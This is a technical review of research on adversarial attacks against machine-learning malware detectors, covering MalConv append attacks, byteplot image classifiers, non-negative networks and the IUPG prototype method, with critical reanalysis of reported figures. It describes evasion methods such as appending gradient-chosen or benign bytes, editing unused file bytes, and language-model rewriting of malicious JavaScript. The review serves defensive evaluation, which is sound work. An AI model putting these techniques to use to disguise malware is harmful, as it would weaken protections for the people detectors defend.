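A classifier's feature space is the set of numerical inputs it can receive, and its problem space is the set of real objects those inputs represent, here program files. The two are almost the same for photographs, since any list of pixel values in the permitted range is a valid image, but most points in a malware classifier's feature space correspond to no working program. A tester can use a gradient to work out how the numbers should change, but still needs a file that produces those numbers and runs.

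*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes this relation formally and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an attack with a real file to exist. It also reports an automated attack that took, on average, less than two minutes per malware sample to produce a variant that evaded a hardened classifier. The need for a working file limits an attacker's choices but offers little defence on its own.

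Changing a file can also alter features that the tester did not intend to change. For example, appending text to a program changes its length and byte counts, and a detector may use both. The tester therefore has to run the altered file through the whole detector instead of editing the features directly.

MalConv uses a table to convert each byte value into a set of learned numbers. The table has few entries, so a gradient step usually ends between them, and the tester has to use a nearby byte value instead. This rounding removes some of the effect of the computed noise.

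### Random, benign and gradient-chosen bytes

Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues published an early test of this kind in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*. They trained the MalConv network on half of a set of 9,195 malicious and 4,000 benign files, tested it on the other half, and repeated the split three times. They then appended up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malicious test files, which is 1% of the million bytes that their version of the network read. 60% of the files evaded detection when the bytes were chosen using gradients, but the paper described random bytes as "not really effective".

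In the one file that Kolosnjaji and colleagues examined closely, the gradient-chosen content consisted mostly of a few repeated byte values, while the random content used all values about equally. They also found that the network was most sensitive to the first bytes of a file, so the end of the file is a poor place for an attacker to add content.

Suciu, Coull and Johns repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*. They compared three copies of MalConv that differed in their training data, and used 400 malicious files that the network under test had detected correctly. The share of such files whose verdict changes to benign is the flip rate. With 10,000 appended bytes, the flip rates were:

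| Training files | Random bytes | Benign bytes | Gradient-chosen bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,598 | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| 900,000 (the public EMBER collection) | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million | 0% | 1% | 71% |

Adding 500, 2,000 or 5,000 random bytes also failed. Benign bytes, taken from the beginnings of harmless files, had a clear effect only on the network with the least training data. Gradient-chosen bytes worked best on the network with the most training data. Testing with only random and benign bytes would have given the wrong ranking of the three networks against an attacker who can compute gradients.

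Suciu and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting. The smallest training set was too small for a network of this size, so the network probably learned particular byte sequences from its few benign files, and those sequences could mislead it when they appeared in malware. Its gradient was also a poor guide for a one-step attack. The network trained on the most data had learned more about how bytes follow one another, which made a single gradient more informative. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it separately from other differences between the networks.

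MalConv's design helps explain why random bytes failed and gradient-chosen bytes succeeded. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, so added bytes that produce no strong response leave the output almost unchanged, however many there are. Gradient-chosen bytes can produce a stronger response than anything in the original file, and the network then keeps that response instead. It does not record where a response occurred, so a response at the end of the file counts as much as one at the beginning.

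The 71% applies only to files shorter than 990,000 bytes. In a separate sample of 200 malicious files, 13% already exceeded the network's 2 MB limit, so bytes appended to them would not reach the network. However, Suciu and colleagues found that changing unused bytes inside a file was more efficient than appending bytes. Changing about 1,000 bytes in each file produced a flip rate of 27% on the best-trained network, compared with about 20% for appending the same number.

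The altered files rarely evaded a second network. Of those that evaded the EMBER network or the network trained on the most data, at most two per experiment also evaded the other. Results from a substitute network are therefore less informative for malware than for images, where computed noise often transfers. The malware result covers only single-step attacks.

Suciu and colleagues could not reproduce the 60% result. None of the files they made with their version of Kolosnjaji and colleagues' method evaded detection, and some of the added bytes kept cycling through the same values instead of settling. The two versions differed at least in how they filled the unused part of the input. Kolosnjaji and colleagues used zeros, which are also ordinary byte values, whereas Suciu and colleagues used a separate padding symbol. The failed reproduction casts doubt on how general the 60% figure is, but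 it does not show that the original measurement was wrong.

### Why the results for random bytes disagree

At Florida International University (FIU), researchers compared MalConv with a small image-based network that reads each file as a 100 × 100 byteplot. They limited the added content to 10% of the file's size and reported these evasion rates:

| Added content | MalConv | Image-based network |
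|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 54.66% | 5.66% |
| Benign bytes | 44.22% | 5.11% |
| Random bytes adjusted with FGSM | 55.18% | 100% |
| Benign bytes adjusted with FGSM | 55.19% | 46.69% |

Tests of random bytes against MalConv have produced very different results. Suciu and colleagues reported 0%, while FIU reported 54.66%. Suciu and colleagues also say that earlier work by Kolosnjaji and colleagues found up to 15%.

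The 15% evasion rate for random bytes may mostly reflect malware that the network already missed. Kolosnjaji and colleagues define the evasion rate as the share of malicious files that evade the network, and they drew their 200 files at random from the malicious test files. Their network detected 84.7% of malware on average, so it missed about 15% of unmodified malicious files. If the evasion rate includes those misses, random bytes may not have changed any verdicts. The 60% rate for gradient-chosen bytes would then mean that about 53% of the initially detected files evaded the network after the bytes were added, assuming that the files missed at the start stayed missed.

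The counting method cannot explain FIU's result, because FIU's copy of MalConv was 95.29% accurate. A small training set is not enough to explain it either. Suciu and colleagues built their smallest training set to resemble Kolosnjaji and colleagues' data. The network trained on it was only 73% accurate on a large set of later files, but random bytes never changed its classification of a file.

The amount added could matter more. Ten per cent of a 1 MB file is 100,000 bytes, ten times the maximum that the other two groups added. The number of attempts may also differ. FIU calls its append tests "brute-force", which suggests repeated tries on the same file. If each try had an independent 0.2% chance of success, a single try on each of 400 files would produce no successes almost half the time, but about 400 tries per file would give an evasion rate of 55%.

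The classification task is another possible cause. FIU trained the image-based network to sort malware into families but describes the attacker's goal as getting malware classified as benign. Assigning a file to the wrong malicious family is a classification error, but the file has not evaded detection. If the count includes such errors, the rates are not comparable with those for a two-class detector.

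FIU's figures suggest that the content of the added bytes contributed little to MalConv's failures. Adjusting random bytes with FGSM raised the evasion rate by half a percentage point, whereas in Suciu and colleagues' largest test it raised the rate from 0% to 71%. Something common to all four tests, such as the added length or the way the network handled padding, may have caused most of the evasions. Appending the same number of padding symbols to the same files would be a simple way to test this.

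FIU concludes that image-based classification is intrinsically robust to appended bytes. The two append tests support this for additions of up to 10%. The image-based network misclassified 3.7% of unaltered files, so appending may have added only about two percentage points of error. But an attacker can choose the most effective kind of content, which succeeded every time against the image-based network. By this worst-case measure, MalConv was less vulnerable than the image-based network.

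### Files that are mostly padding

A byteplot classifier that shrinks every image to a fixed size is vulnerable to large amounts of added content. Peters and Farhat (2023), in *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning*, tested this on a 2015 Microsoft collection of about 10,900 malicious files from nine families. Their baseline network shrank each byteplot to 224 × 224 pixels and classified 96.3% of 1,000 test files correctly. When they enlarged the files to 100 million bytes each, accuracy fell to 22.8% if the added content was null bytes, which appear as black pixels, and to 4.3% if it was uniform noise.

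The network assigned every file enlarged with null bytes to one family, Lollipop, so its 22.8% accuracy was that family's share of the test set and not a sign that it still recognised some of the files. With uniform noise, it divided the files among three families whose ordinary members tend to look noisy or that the network tended to predict for other reasons.

These results are compatible with FIU's low evasion rates because the amounts of added content differ so much. After a 10% addition, the original file still fills at least 91% of the image. An average file in Peters and Farhat's training data has roughly 630,000 bytes, so after the enlargement it fills about 0.6% of the image, or less than one and a half of the 224 rows of pixels. Anyone who claims that a byteplot classifier resists appended content therefore needs to state how much content the tester added.

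Peters and Farhat's remedy avoids shrinking the image:

1. Cut the full-size byteplot into patches of 224 × 224 pixels.
2. Use a convolutional network to turn each patch into a list of features.
3. Give each patch an attention score, a learned estimate of how useful it is for the decision.
4. Average the features of the 12 patches with the highest scores, weighted by score, and classify the result.

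The limit of 12 patches is essential, because accuracy on enlarged files was only 3% to 5% without it. Each patch of noise received a tiny score, but an enlarged file has about 2,000 patches, so the noise's combined share of the total weight exceeded 80% in some cases.

Of the two versions with the limit, the one that handled noise better was 97.3% accurate on ordinary files, 94.0% on files enlarged with null bytes and 84.5% on files enlarged with noise. The other was more accurate on files enlarged with null bytes (96.6%) but less accurate on ordinary files (95.0%). The main drawback was computing time, which was about 2.5 milliseconds for an ordinary file and 186 for an enlarged one, compared with about 0.1 for the baseline in both cases.

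None of the added content was designed to attract a high attention score. Peters and Farhat expect their network to have difficulty when the added content comes from benign files or other malware families, and a few such patches could displace genuine patches from the top 12. The experiment shows that the network can ignore large amounts of meaningless content, but not that it resists append attacks in general.

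### Images that correspond to no program

A program can normally still run after content is appended to it, but Peters and Farhat could not confirm this for their files because Microsoft had removed the headers for safety. Many other noise tests on byteplots change the image itself, and most of the resulting images do not correspond to any working file.

Catak, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation based malware detection using convolutional neural networks*, added Gaussian, Poisson and Laplace noise to malware images to enlarge their training set fivefold. Their images have three colour channels: one holds the byte values, another is calculated from those values, and the last is always zero. Noise breaks these rules, so the noisy images are not byteplots of any file. That is acceptable in training data, but the experiment therefore did not test resistance to an attack.

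The reported gain is also hard to trust. The main table lists 83% accuracy for the conventional network and up to 100% for networks trained with noise. But the best result for Gaussian noise is 99% in the table and 92.2% in the text. Weighting the published recall for each class by the number of files in that class gives the conventional network an accuracy of about 46%, not 83%. Near-perfect scores would also be easy to reach if noisy copies of the same file ended up in both the training and test sets.

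The method in *CSMC* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compresses a malware image before it is shared or classified. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the compressed version, which imitates interference during transmission, not a change that a malware author could make to a file. With a standard deviation of 0.05, their classifier stayed above 90% accuracy, while accuracy with three classical compression methods was between 20% and 75%.

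Most of the accuracy gap between CSMC and the classical methods probably existed before noise was added. On clean Windows malware, CSMC was about 98% accurate and the classical methods between 41% and 75%. Comparing their robustness would require knowing how much accuracy each method lost, and CSMC may have lost up to eight percentage points.

A bachelor's thesis from Delft in June 2026 is more explicit about the distance between image and file. Tănăsescu (2026), in *Robustness of CNN-based malware byteplot classification under standard image transformations*, tested a ResNet18 network on 12 malware families and two benign classes. The conventionally trained network classified almost 100% of unaltered byteplots correctly. On altered grey-scale byteplots, its accuracy was:

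| Change to the image | Accuracy | Counterpart in a working file |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 4° | 86–88% | None |
| Rotation by 10° | 48–49% | None |
| Left-right flip | 96% | Only with code that restores the original bytes |
| Top-bottom flip | 40% | Approximate: the same parts in a different order |

The network also tolerated moderate changes in brightness and contrast, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain point. Tănăsescu concludes that the network relied on the vertical position of content in the image. A left-right flip keeps each row in place, while a top-bottom flip moves the beginning of the file to the end.

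Tănăsescu calls the image changes imperfect proxies for changes to files, and some are less faithful than he suggests. He compares halving the brightness to an encoding that the program could reverse when it starts, but halving turns byte values 116 and 117 both into 58, so the program could not recover the original. He also altered the images after shrinking them, when one pixel may already combine many bytes. The rotation results help show what the network learned, but they don't estimate how often real malware would evade it.

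The malware in this dataset was synthetic and disabled, so the near-perfect baseline may not carry over to files from real attacks. The tests on MalConv are closer to practice in that respect, but the networks tested are several years old. Neither set of rates applies directly to a detector in use today.

### Training on altered samples

The easiest defence is to include altered samples in training. Tănăsescu replaced a quarter of the training images with distorted ones, and accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% on flipped images, but only to about 70% on images rotated by 10°. Accuracy on clean images did not fall, though the task was so easy that a small drop might not have shown.

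Training on one kind of change helped mostly with that same change, as is often the case for noise on photographs. Training on left-right flips helped only with those flips, but training on top-bottom flips also helped with images turned by 180°, as one would expect from a network that depends on vertical position.

Peters and Farhat cite earlier experiments by Khormali and colleagues in which appending computed images to Windows files caused misclassification in 98.9% of cases. Training on such files removed the effect. This is evidence that the training protects against that particular attack, but it doesn't show how the retrained network would respond to new content computed against it.

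### Removing features at random

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, proposed setting a random share of the network's input features to zero, both in training and in use. Their detector took its input from Windows audit logs rather than from files. Each of its 10,000 yes-or-no features recorded whether a program had caused a certain event or short sequence of events.

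In the attack test, the tester could change up to ten features of a malicious program from "no" to "yes" but none from "yes" to "no", which is equivalent to adding content without removing any. If the network ignores 80% of the features, an average of two of the ten additions remain, and the probability that all ten are removed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. This also removes most of the genuine evidence, but the network has learned to classify programs from the features that remain.

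Wang and colleagues measured resistance as accuracy on the altered samples, which they computed separately for each network:

| Training | Accuracy | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 93.99% | 30.00% |
| Adversarial training | 92.68% | 26.07% |
| Random removal of 80% | 93.08% | 62.30% |
| Both | 94.81% | 68.77% |

Random removal appears to lower accuracy by 0.91 percentage points, though the difference may be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues varied the removal rate, accuracy rose from 93.92% at a rate of 30% to 95.20% at 40%, even though the network had less information. The loss was clearer at a removal rate of 90%, where accuracy was 90.88% and resistance was 64.86%.

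The researchers compared the networks without setting them to the same false-positive rate, so some of the gain in resistance may come from labelling more programs as malware. Half of the test programs were benign, so a network with 93.08% accuracy could have a false-positive rate anywhere from 0% to almost 14%.

Wang and colleagues argue that random removal also hides the gradient. If x is the input and m is a list of random zeros and ones, the network receives the entry-by-entry product x · m, and the gradient with respect to x contains the unknown m. With added noise, the network would receive x + m, and m would drop out of that step of the calculation. They therefore assumed an attacker who knows the removal rate and guesses one m. An attacker could instead average over many guesses, and the reported results do not cover that case. More than a third of the altered samples still succeeded,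 so their conclusion that a successful attack is impossible is also too strong.

### Networks that cannot learn benign features

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) aimed to stop detectors from learning the benign features that append attacks exploit. It required the network's weights to be non-negative, so that each feature could only raise the malware score or leave it unchanged.

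The simplest case is a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, in which each x is 1 if the file has a feature and 0 if it doesn't. Adding content can turn zeros into ones but not ones into zeros. If no weight is negative, added content cannot lower the score, so a file above the threshold stays above it. The argument extends to several layers if the functions between them never decrease as their input rises. This guarantee holds however much content is added, whereas certificates based on voting hold only up to a certain number of added bytes.

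Restricting a network to non-negative weights suits malware detection because attackers want their malware classified as benign and have no reason to make a harmless program look malicious. But the detector also loses information. Suppose a backup program encrypts many files, as ransomware does, but also has features found almost only in legitimate software. Unlike an ordinary network, a non-negative network cannot use those features to lower the program's malware score, so its designer has to accept either more false alarms or a higher threshold that misses more malware.

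Fleshman and colleagues applied the restriction to MalConv, but the guarantee did not hold. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites three later studies in which malware with appended content still evaded the non-negative version, and attributes this to the table of learned numbers for each byte. An appended byte replaces padding that the network already processed. If the number is 0.5 for padding and 0.2 for the new byte, the input to the next layer falls even though neither number is negative, and the malware score can fall too.

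*Mal2GCN* applies non-negative weights to a network that processes a graph instead of raw bytes. This guarantees that adding benign-looking code to a program's functions cannot change a correct malware verdict to a benign one. The guarantee does not cover malware that the detector already misses, or attacks that change the malicious patterns instead of adding to them.

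## The Innocent Until Proven Guilty study and its matched baseline

Non-negative networks exclude benign features by restricting the weights. Innocent Until Proven Guilty (IUPG) has a similar aim but relies on training instead of weight restrictions. Kutt and colleagues suspected that conventional networks perform poorly on content unlike their training data, whether it fills all or part of the input. If so, this weakness could cause both false positives on noise and missed malware when content is appended to it. They tested for both errors on images and malware, comparing each IUPG network with a network that had the same hidden layers but was trained with cross-entropy loss.

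All four researchers worked at Palo Alto Networks. They presented the study on 27 May 2021 at IEEE's *4th Deep Learning and Security Workshop*, one day after the company filed a patent application on the method. The study tested small convolutional networks from that time, so its results are weak evidence of current detectors' error rates.

### Prototypes and distances

A conventional network's last layer outputs one raw score per class. IUPG's last layer instead maps each input to a point in a 32-dimensional space. IUPG then classifies the input by how far its point lies from the points of a few learned inputs, called prototypes.

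1. The designer assigns one or more prototypes to each target class, meaning each class with a recognisable structure. A prototype has the same form as a real input. For MNIST, it is a grid of 28 × 28 values, all of which training can adjust.
2. The network processes the input and the prototypes with the same weights. This gives a point u for the input and a point v for each prototype.
3. The distance between the two points is a weighted sum over the coordinates, d = e^(α_1) · |u_1 − v_1| + … + e^(α_32) · |u_32 − v_32|. Training also adjusts the α values, so some coordinates count for more than others. The exponential keeps every weight positive.
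4. A bounding function turns d into D = 2/(1 + e^(−2d)) − 1, which is the hyperbolic tangent of d. D is 0 at the prototype and approaches 1 far away from it.
5. If D is below a threshold for the nearest prototype, the input gets that prototype's class. If no prototype is close enough, it gets none of the classes.

The confidence in a class is therefore 1 − D for the nearest prototype of that class.

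Training starts with prototypes that resemble real data. For each digit, Kutt and colleagues found the centre of all its training images, took the image nearest to that centre and added slight noise. They did the same for groups of malicious scripts with similar vocabulary. When inputs are very large or the designer wants many prototypes, each prototype can instead be a weighted blend of fixed training examples. An older technique, convolutional prototype learning, defines prototypes directly as points in the output space, but Kutt and colleagues observed that several of these often merged into one.

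The loss for one training example is

L = −[γ y_1 log(1 − D_1) + (1 − y_1) log D_1] − … − [γ y_c log(1 − D_c) + (1 − y_c) log D_c]

There are c target classes, and D_i is the bounded distance to the nearest prototype of class i. The label y_i is 1 if the example belongs to class i and 0 otherwise. The constant γ sets the weight of pulling an example towards its own class relative to pushing it away from the others. Small constants keep the logarithms finite.

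An off-target example, such as random noise, has the label 0 for every class, so only the second kind of term remains and training pushes the example away from all prototypes. Kutt and colleagues suggest the off-target label for any class without a structure of its own. A network that sorts pictures into "cat" and "not cat" would have prototypes only for cats, because the pictures without a cat have no structure in common. A network that sorts pictures into "cat" and "dog" would have prototypes for both animals, and the designer would add off-target examples.

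### An example with two classes

Suppose a network has to recognise the digits 0 and 1. Each has one prototype, the output space has two coordinates instead of 32, and all weights and γ are 1. The prototype for 0 lies at (0, 0) and the prototype for 1 at (3, 0). An image lands at (0.2, 0.1), which is 0.3 from the first prototype and 2.9 from the second. The bounded distances are 0.291 and 0.994, and the loss depends on what the image actually is:

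| The image is | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| a 0 | (1, 0) | 0.35 |
| a 1 | (0, 1) | 6.34 |
| noise | (0, 0) | 1.24 |

If the image is noise, training moves its point away from the first prototype. At (1.5, 2), it would be 3.5 from both prototypes, and the loss would fall to 0.004. The point (1.5, −2) would give the same loss, as would countless others. The noise samples therefore don't have to share a location, so training does less to encourage the network to learn what they have in common. A conventional noise class trains the network to give noise samples a high score on one particular output, which does more to encourage it to learn the features of the training noise.

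In a malware detector, Kutt and colleagues gave prototypes only to the malicious class and treated benign files as off-target. With a single target class and γ = 1, the loss becomes −[y log(1 − D) + (1 − y) log D]. This is the two-class cross-entropy that Saxe and Berlin used, with 1 − D as the estimated probability of malware. IUPG thus changes how the detector computes this probability, but not the loss applied to it.

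The formula allows benign content to affect the score. If a malicious script lies 0.3 from its nearest prototype, its score is 0.71. Appended content that moves one coordinate 0.7 farther away lowers the score to 0.24. Training may make such shifts rare, but IUPG does not have a guarantee like the one for a truly non-negative network.

The distances to the prototypes don't guarantee low confidence for inputs far from the training data either. Hein and colleagues proved that softmax confidence in a ReLU network approaches 1 as almost any input moves outward. With prototypes, confidence would normally fall if the 32 coordinates kept growing, because the distances to all prototypes would grow too. But Kutt and colleagues used sigmoid functions in the fully connected layers, and these keep outputs between 0 and 1, so an extreme input cannot land arbitrarily far from the prototypes and may land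 close to one.

### How close the baseline is

The image tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The malware tests used JavaScript files and URLs, which the networks processed both as single characters and as tokens (words and symbols).

| Task | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each | 50,000 images | 10,000 images |
| JavaScript, malicious or benign | 450,000 scripts, 30% malicious | 600,000 scripts, 4% malicious |
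| JavaScript, nine malware families | 10,000 scripts per family, plus benign ones | 1,000 scripts per family, plus benign ones |
| URLs, malicious or benign | 14 million, 50% malicious | 2 million, 50% malicious |

Each IUPG network and its baseline shared the same hidden layers, optimiser, batch size and learning rate. Kutt and colleagues had tuned these settings on cross-entropy networks, which favours the baseline. However, IUPG had some tuning of its own, because they chose the number of prototypes by trial. They used four for malicious scripts, and four or 100 for malicious URLs depending on how they defined the prototypes.

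"Innocent Until Proven Guilty" repeated the training with five random seeds where applicable and reported means with standard errors. The standard errors measure how much the results vary between training runs on the same data, but not how much they would vary with another collection of scripts.

The IUPG network and its baseline have "equal topology", but the IUPG network has more weights. On MNIST, one prototype per digit adds 10 × 784 = 7,840 adjustable values, and the wider last layer adds more. These extra values are unlikely to explain much of IUPG's advantage, because they add no layers or filters for processing an input. After training, the prototypes' points no longer change, so the network can store them as ten lists of 32 numbers and discard the prototype images.

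A more important difference is that the baseline for images and malware families uses softmax, whose outputs must sum to 1, while an IUPG network can give every class a low confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues found in their tests that yes-or-no outputs alone reduced errors on noise, so some of IUPG's advantage may come from the same change. A third network with yes-or-no outputs, all-zero labels for noise and no prototypes would separate the effect of the outputs from that of the prototypes, but Kutt and colleagues don't describe one.

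In the experiments that trained on noise, "Innocent Until Proven Guilty" (IUPG) gave the baseline an extra noise class so that it could use the same noise samples as IUPG. Without this class, the comparison would have measured the benefit of training on noise as well as the benefit of IUPG's prototypes.

Kutt and colleagues set the decision thresholds so that neither network exceeded a maximum false-positive rate, except when they tested image networks without noise. For the append tests, the maximum was 0.1% of the benign test scripts, or 576 of 576,000. Setting thresholds on the test set is one of the pitfalls that Arp and colleagues list. It matters less here because both networks had the same advantage and the set was large, but the detection rates may still be slightly too high. In its public demonstration of IUPG on MNIST, Palo Alto Networks recommends a sounder procedure, which is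 to choose the threshold on validation data and then apply it to the test set.

Kutt and colleagues report that IUPG's error rates on ordinary images, scripts and URLs were about the same as the baseline's or lower. IUPG also lost less accuracy than the baseline on URLs collected a year later. Some of the noise-trained image networks became less accurate on ordinary inputs as they became more resistant to noise, but this does not seem to have happened with IUPG.

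### False positives on noise

Kutt and colleagues measured false positives in four settings:

| Networks | Noise in training | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | None | Gaussian noise |
| Image classifiers | None | Random strokes |
| Image classifiers | Gaussian noise | Random strokes |
| JavaScript malware detectors | None | Benign scripts with their tokens in random order |

The random strokes are harder than static because they have connected lines, as digits do. A stroke can also look like a 1 by chance, and a network that labels it 1 is arguably right. Kutt and colleagues therefore used a separate classifier, a random forest, to remove strokes that resembled a real class. The filter makes the remaining errors easier to interpret, but it probably removes some of the most difficult inputs.

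The third setting tests whether training on one kind of noise helps with another. Many noise-trained networks fail this test, and a tester who used Gaussian noise for both training and testing would miss the failure.

Shuffling the tokens of a benign script changes their order but not their counts. The result is usually not a working program, so a false alarm on it matters little in practice. But if a network flags it as malware, the network has probably responded to isolated tokens or accidental combinations, which could also cause false alarms on unusual but genuine scripts.

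Kutt and colleagues report that IUPG produced fewer false positives "by a large margin". Palo Alto Networks puts the reduction at up to 50% on synthetic noise and other out-of-distribution content. This is the largest reduction, not an average, and it does not show how common the errors were. Falls from 2% to 1% and from 80% to 40% are both reductions of 50%, but a network with a 40% false-positive rate would still be unreliable on noise.

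The choice of thresholds makes the result harder to apply. For each network, Kutt and colleagues took all confidence scores on genuine test inputs and based the thresholds on the 75th to 95th percentiles. If this description is taken literally, a threshold at the 95th percentile accepts only the top 5% of genuine inputs, whereas FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts 95% of them.

The test thus measures how often noise gets a confidence that only the most typical genuine inputs reach. Each network has thresholds that suit its own scores, so the comparison doesn't favour a network merely for using a different range of confidence. But the ranking could change at a threshold that someone would actually use. Consider two invented networks:

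- Network A gives 10% of noise images a higher confidence than any genuine image, and the rest a lower confidence than any genuine image.
- Network B gives 5% of noise images a higher confidence than any genuine image, and the other 95% about the same confidence as a middling genuine image.

At the 95th percentile, B has a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 10% for A. At the FPR95 threshold, A's rate is still 10%, but B's is 100%.

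Kutt and colleagues argue that fewer false positives on unfamiliar content would let users choose a lower threshold and detect more genuine cases. The percentile test doesn't show this because it leaves out those lower thresholds. In a test that comes closer to showing it, they mixed Gaussian noise images into the test set, set each threshold so that no more than a fixed share of off-target inputs passed, and counted the errors on genuine images. IUPG's error rate was again equal to or lower than the baseline's, although neither network had trained on noise. The company's demonstration uses the same calculation at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

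Estimating the lowest of these rates requires many noise images. With 10,000 of them, a rate of 0.01% allows one false positive, so one unusual image can determine the threshold and change the error rate on genuine digits.

These tests used only randomly generated inputs, but an attacker can compute inputs. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) analysed attacks that use computed inputs from outside the training distribution. In *Fooling machine learning models*, Hu and Pang (2025) used generative networks to make unfamiliar inputs that a classifier mislabels. An attacker could similarly search for inputs that land near an IUPG prototype. Kutt and colleagues' noise tests didn't include such a search, so the reduction of up to 50% applies only to accidental false positives.

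### Benign content appended to scripts

For the append test, Kutt and colleagues added random pieces of benign scripts to the end of malicious ones, trying 20 pieces per malicious script. An attempt succeeded if the network classified the original as malicious and the longer version as benign. The benign pieces came from the same part of the data as the malicious script, so the test used no content from the training files.

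With 10,000 appended characters, the baseline's verdict flipped more than 50% of the time. Palo Alto Networks reports that the verdicts of IUPG networks flipped up to ten times less often. These two figures may not come from the same task and fragment length, so they don't show that IUPG's flip rate at 10,000 characters was 5%.

The first figure also depends on how successes were counted. "More than 50% of the time" suggests a share of all trials. If it were instead the share of scripts for which at least one of the 20 pieces worked, a success rate of only 3.4% per piece would reach 50%, assuming independent trials. The share of scripts matters more for a malware author who can keep trying, because one working piece is enough.

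Palo Alto Networks stresses that the baseline was well over 99% accurate on ordinary test scripts. But 96% of those scripts were benign, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 96% accurate. An accuracy of exactly 99% would mean 6,000 errors on the 600,000 scripts. If 576 of those errors were false alarms, the other 5,424 would be missed malware, nearly 23% of all malicious scripts. A detector can therefore have high overall accuracy and still miss a good deal of malware, even before anyone appends content.

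The baseline's flip rate of over 50% is much higher than the 1% that Suciu and colleagues measured for their best-trained MalConv network with 10,000 benign bytes. Scripts are often much shorter than Windows programs, so 10,000 characters probably made up a larger share of the file. The threshold may also matter, because a maximum false-positive rate of 0.1% can require a high threshold, and malware that scores just above it needs only a small drop in score to be classified as benign. Other cross-entropy networks may be far less vulnerable than this detector was on these scripts.

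The data sources may also have made the baseline more vulnerable. The benign scripts came from the million most popular websites, and most of the malicious ones came from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many security products. A network can reduce its training loss by learning signs of a popular website, just as the Android detector in Arp and colleagues' example learned the address of Google's store. Appended pieces from popular websites contain the same signs. A test with benign scripts from a different source, such as small private websites or company software, would measure how much of the baseline's weakness comes from this shortcut.

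IUPG may resist the append because it learns fewer features of benign content, which is the explanation Kutt and colleagues give, but they did not measure this directly. A tester could measure it by adding the same benign pieces to many different files and comparing how far they move the score in each direction.

### Training on appended fragments

The obvious alternative to prototypes is to train an ordinary network on malware with appended content. In each pass through the training data, Kutt and colleagues appended a random benign fragment of 1,000 to 5,000 characters to a third of the malicious scripts, for both the IUPG networks and the baselines.

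This training failed to protect the two-class baseline (malicious versus benign scripts) once the fragments were longer than those used in training. A plausible reason is that the network had learned to tolerate a limited amount of benign evidence, and longer fragments contain more of it.

The fragment-trained IUPG networks were again less vulnerable than the fragment-trained baselines, and Kutt and colleagues recommend using both methods together. But the experiment doesn't rule out that a baseline could match them. Training a baseline with fragments of up to 50,000 characters might have protected it against appends of 10,000 characters. This would take more computing time and leave longer appends untested, but a designer who discovered the failure would try it first.

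The networks that sorted malware into nine families were less vulnerable than the two-class networks. Kutt and colleagues attribute this to the variety within the classes. The single "malicious" class covered hundreds of families, so its features had to be more general, and benign content is more likely to resemble a general feature by chance. This difference suggests that tests on a few well-known families will overestimate a general detector's resistance.

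All of these append tests were black-box, since the fragments did not depend on the network. *REPLICANT*, a 2026 study of attacks on Android malware detectors, recommends white-box attacks for measuring the effect of adversarial training, because a black-box result depends on both how robust the network is and how hard it is to find a successful change without access to the network. The same reasoning applies to IUPG, since benign fragments that seldom work by chance might work often if a tester chose them with knowledge of the prototypes.

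Suciu and colleagues found such a gap on their best-trained MalConv network, where gradient-chosen bytes worked far better than benign ones. If IUPG's advantage disappeared in a test with gradient-chosen content, IUPG would still help against attackers who paste in ordinary code, but the claim of lower vulnerability would apply only to that kind of attack.

Kutt and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, deep learning had no generic solution for append attacks on malware. Their comparison did not include a non-negative network, although Fleshman and colleagues had proposed one in 2018. That method had its own failures, but it would have been harder to beat than a plain cross-entropy network. *More Is Never Less* (2026) continues this approach by proposing a monotone network, whose score cannot fall when content is added, as a defence against additive attacks.

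### Injected scripts and rewritten scripts

Kutt and colleagues also tested IUPG on real malicious scripts that attackers had injected into larger benign files. An IUPG network detected 2,259 of them, while an ensemble of cross-entropy networks detected 76. The ensemble had missed less malware than IUPG on the ordinary test set at the same false-positive rate, so generally poor performance cannot explain its failure on the injected scripts.

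This is the most striking result in the study, but the comparison is unmatched because the group of networks was larger than the IUPG network and had a different structure. The counts also can't be converted to detection rates without the total number of injections in the collection. IUPG found about 90% of the injections if there were 2,500, but only 9% if there were 25,000. The ratio of 30 to 1 is the same in both cases.

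IUPG is meant to force attackers to change the malicious part itself, which they can do. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, later used language models to rewrite malicious JavaScript step by step and found that enough rewriting can lead many malware classifiers to label it benign. An append test does not measure resistance to this kind of attack because it leaves the malicious part unchanged. IUPG might even be at a disadvantage, because a detector that relies only on malicious patterns has no other evidence once those patterns change, though the study did not test this.

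The patent application also describes a combined detector. An IUPG network and a cross-entropy network each extract features from a script, and a third model, based on decision trees, uses both sets of features to classify it. Benign content could still influence the classification through the cross-entropy features, so the flip rate of the IUPG network alone does not measure the flip rate of the combined detector.

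### FGSM and the bounded distance

In the last group of tests, Kutt and colleagues used FGSM to compute noise for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images that the networks had classified correctly, and increased the step size. IUPG networks kept more of their accuracy than the baselines. The same was true after FGSM adversarial training, with ε = 0.25 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST.

The training mixed two losses, one on clean images and one on altered images. In Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, a constant α, unrelated to the distance weights in IUPG, sets the share of the clean loss. Kutt and colleagues used α = 0.9 for MNIST and 0.5 for Fashion-MNIST. If they followed the original formula, altered images accounted for only 10% of the MNIST loss, and a larger share might have helped the baseline more.

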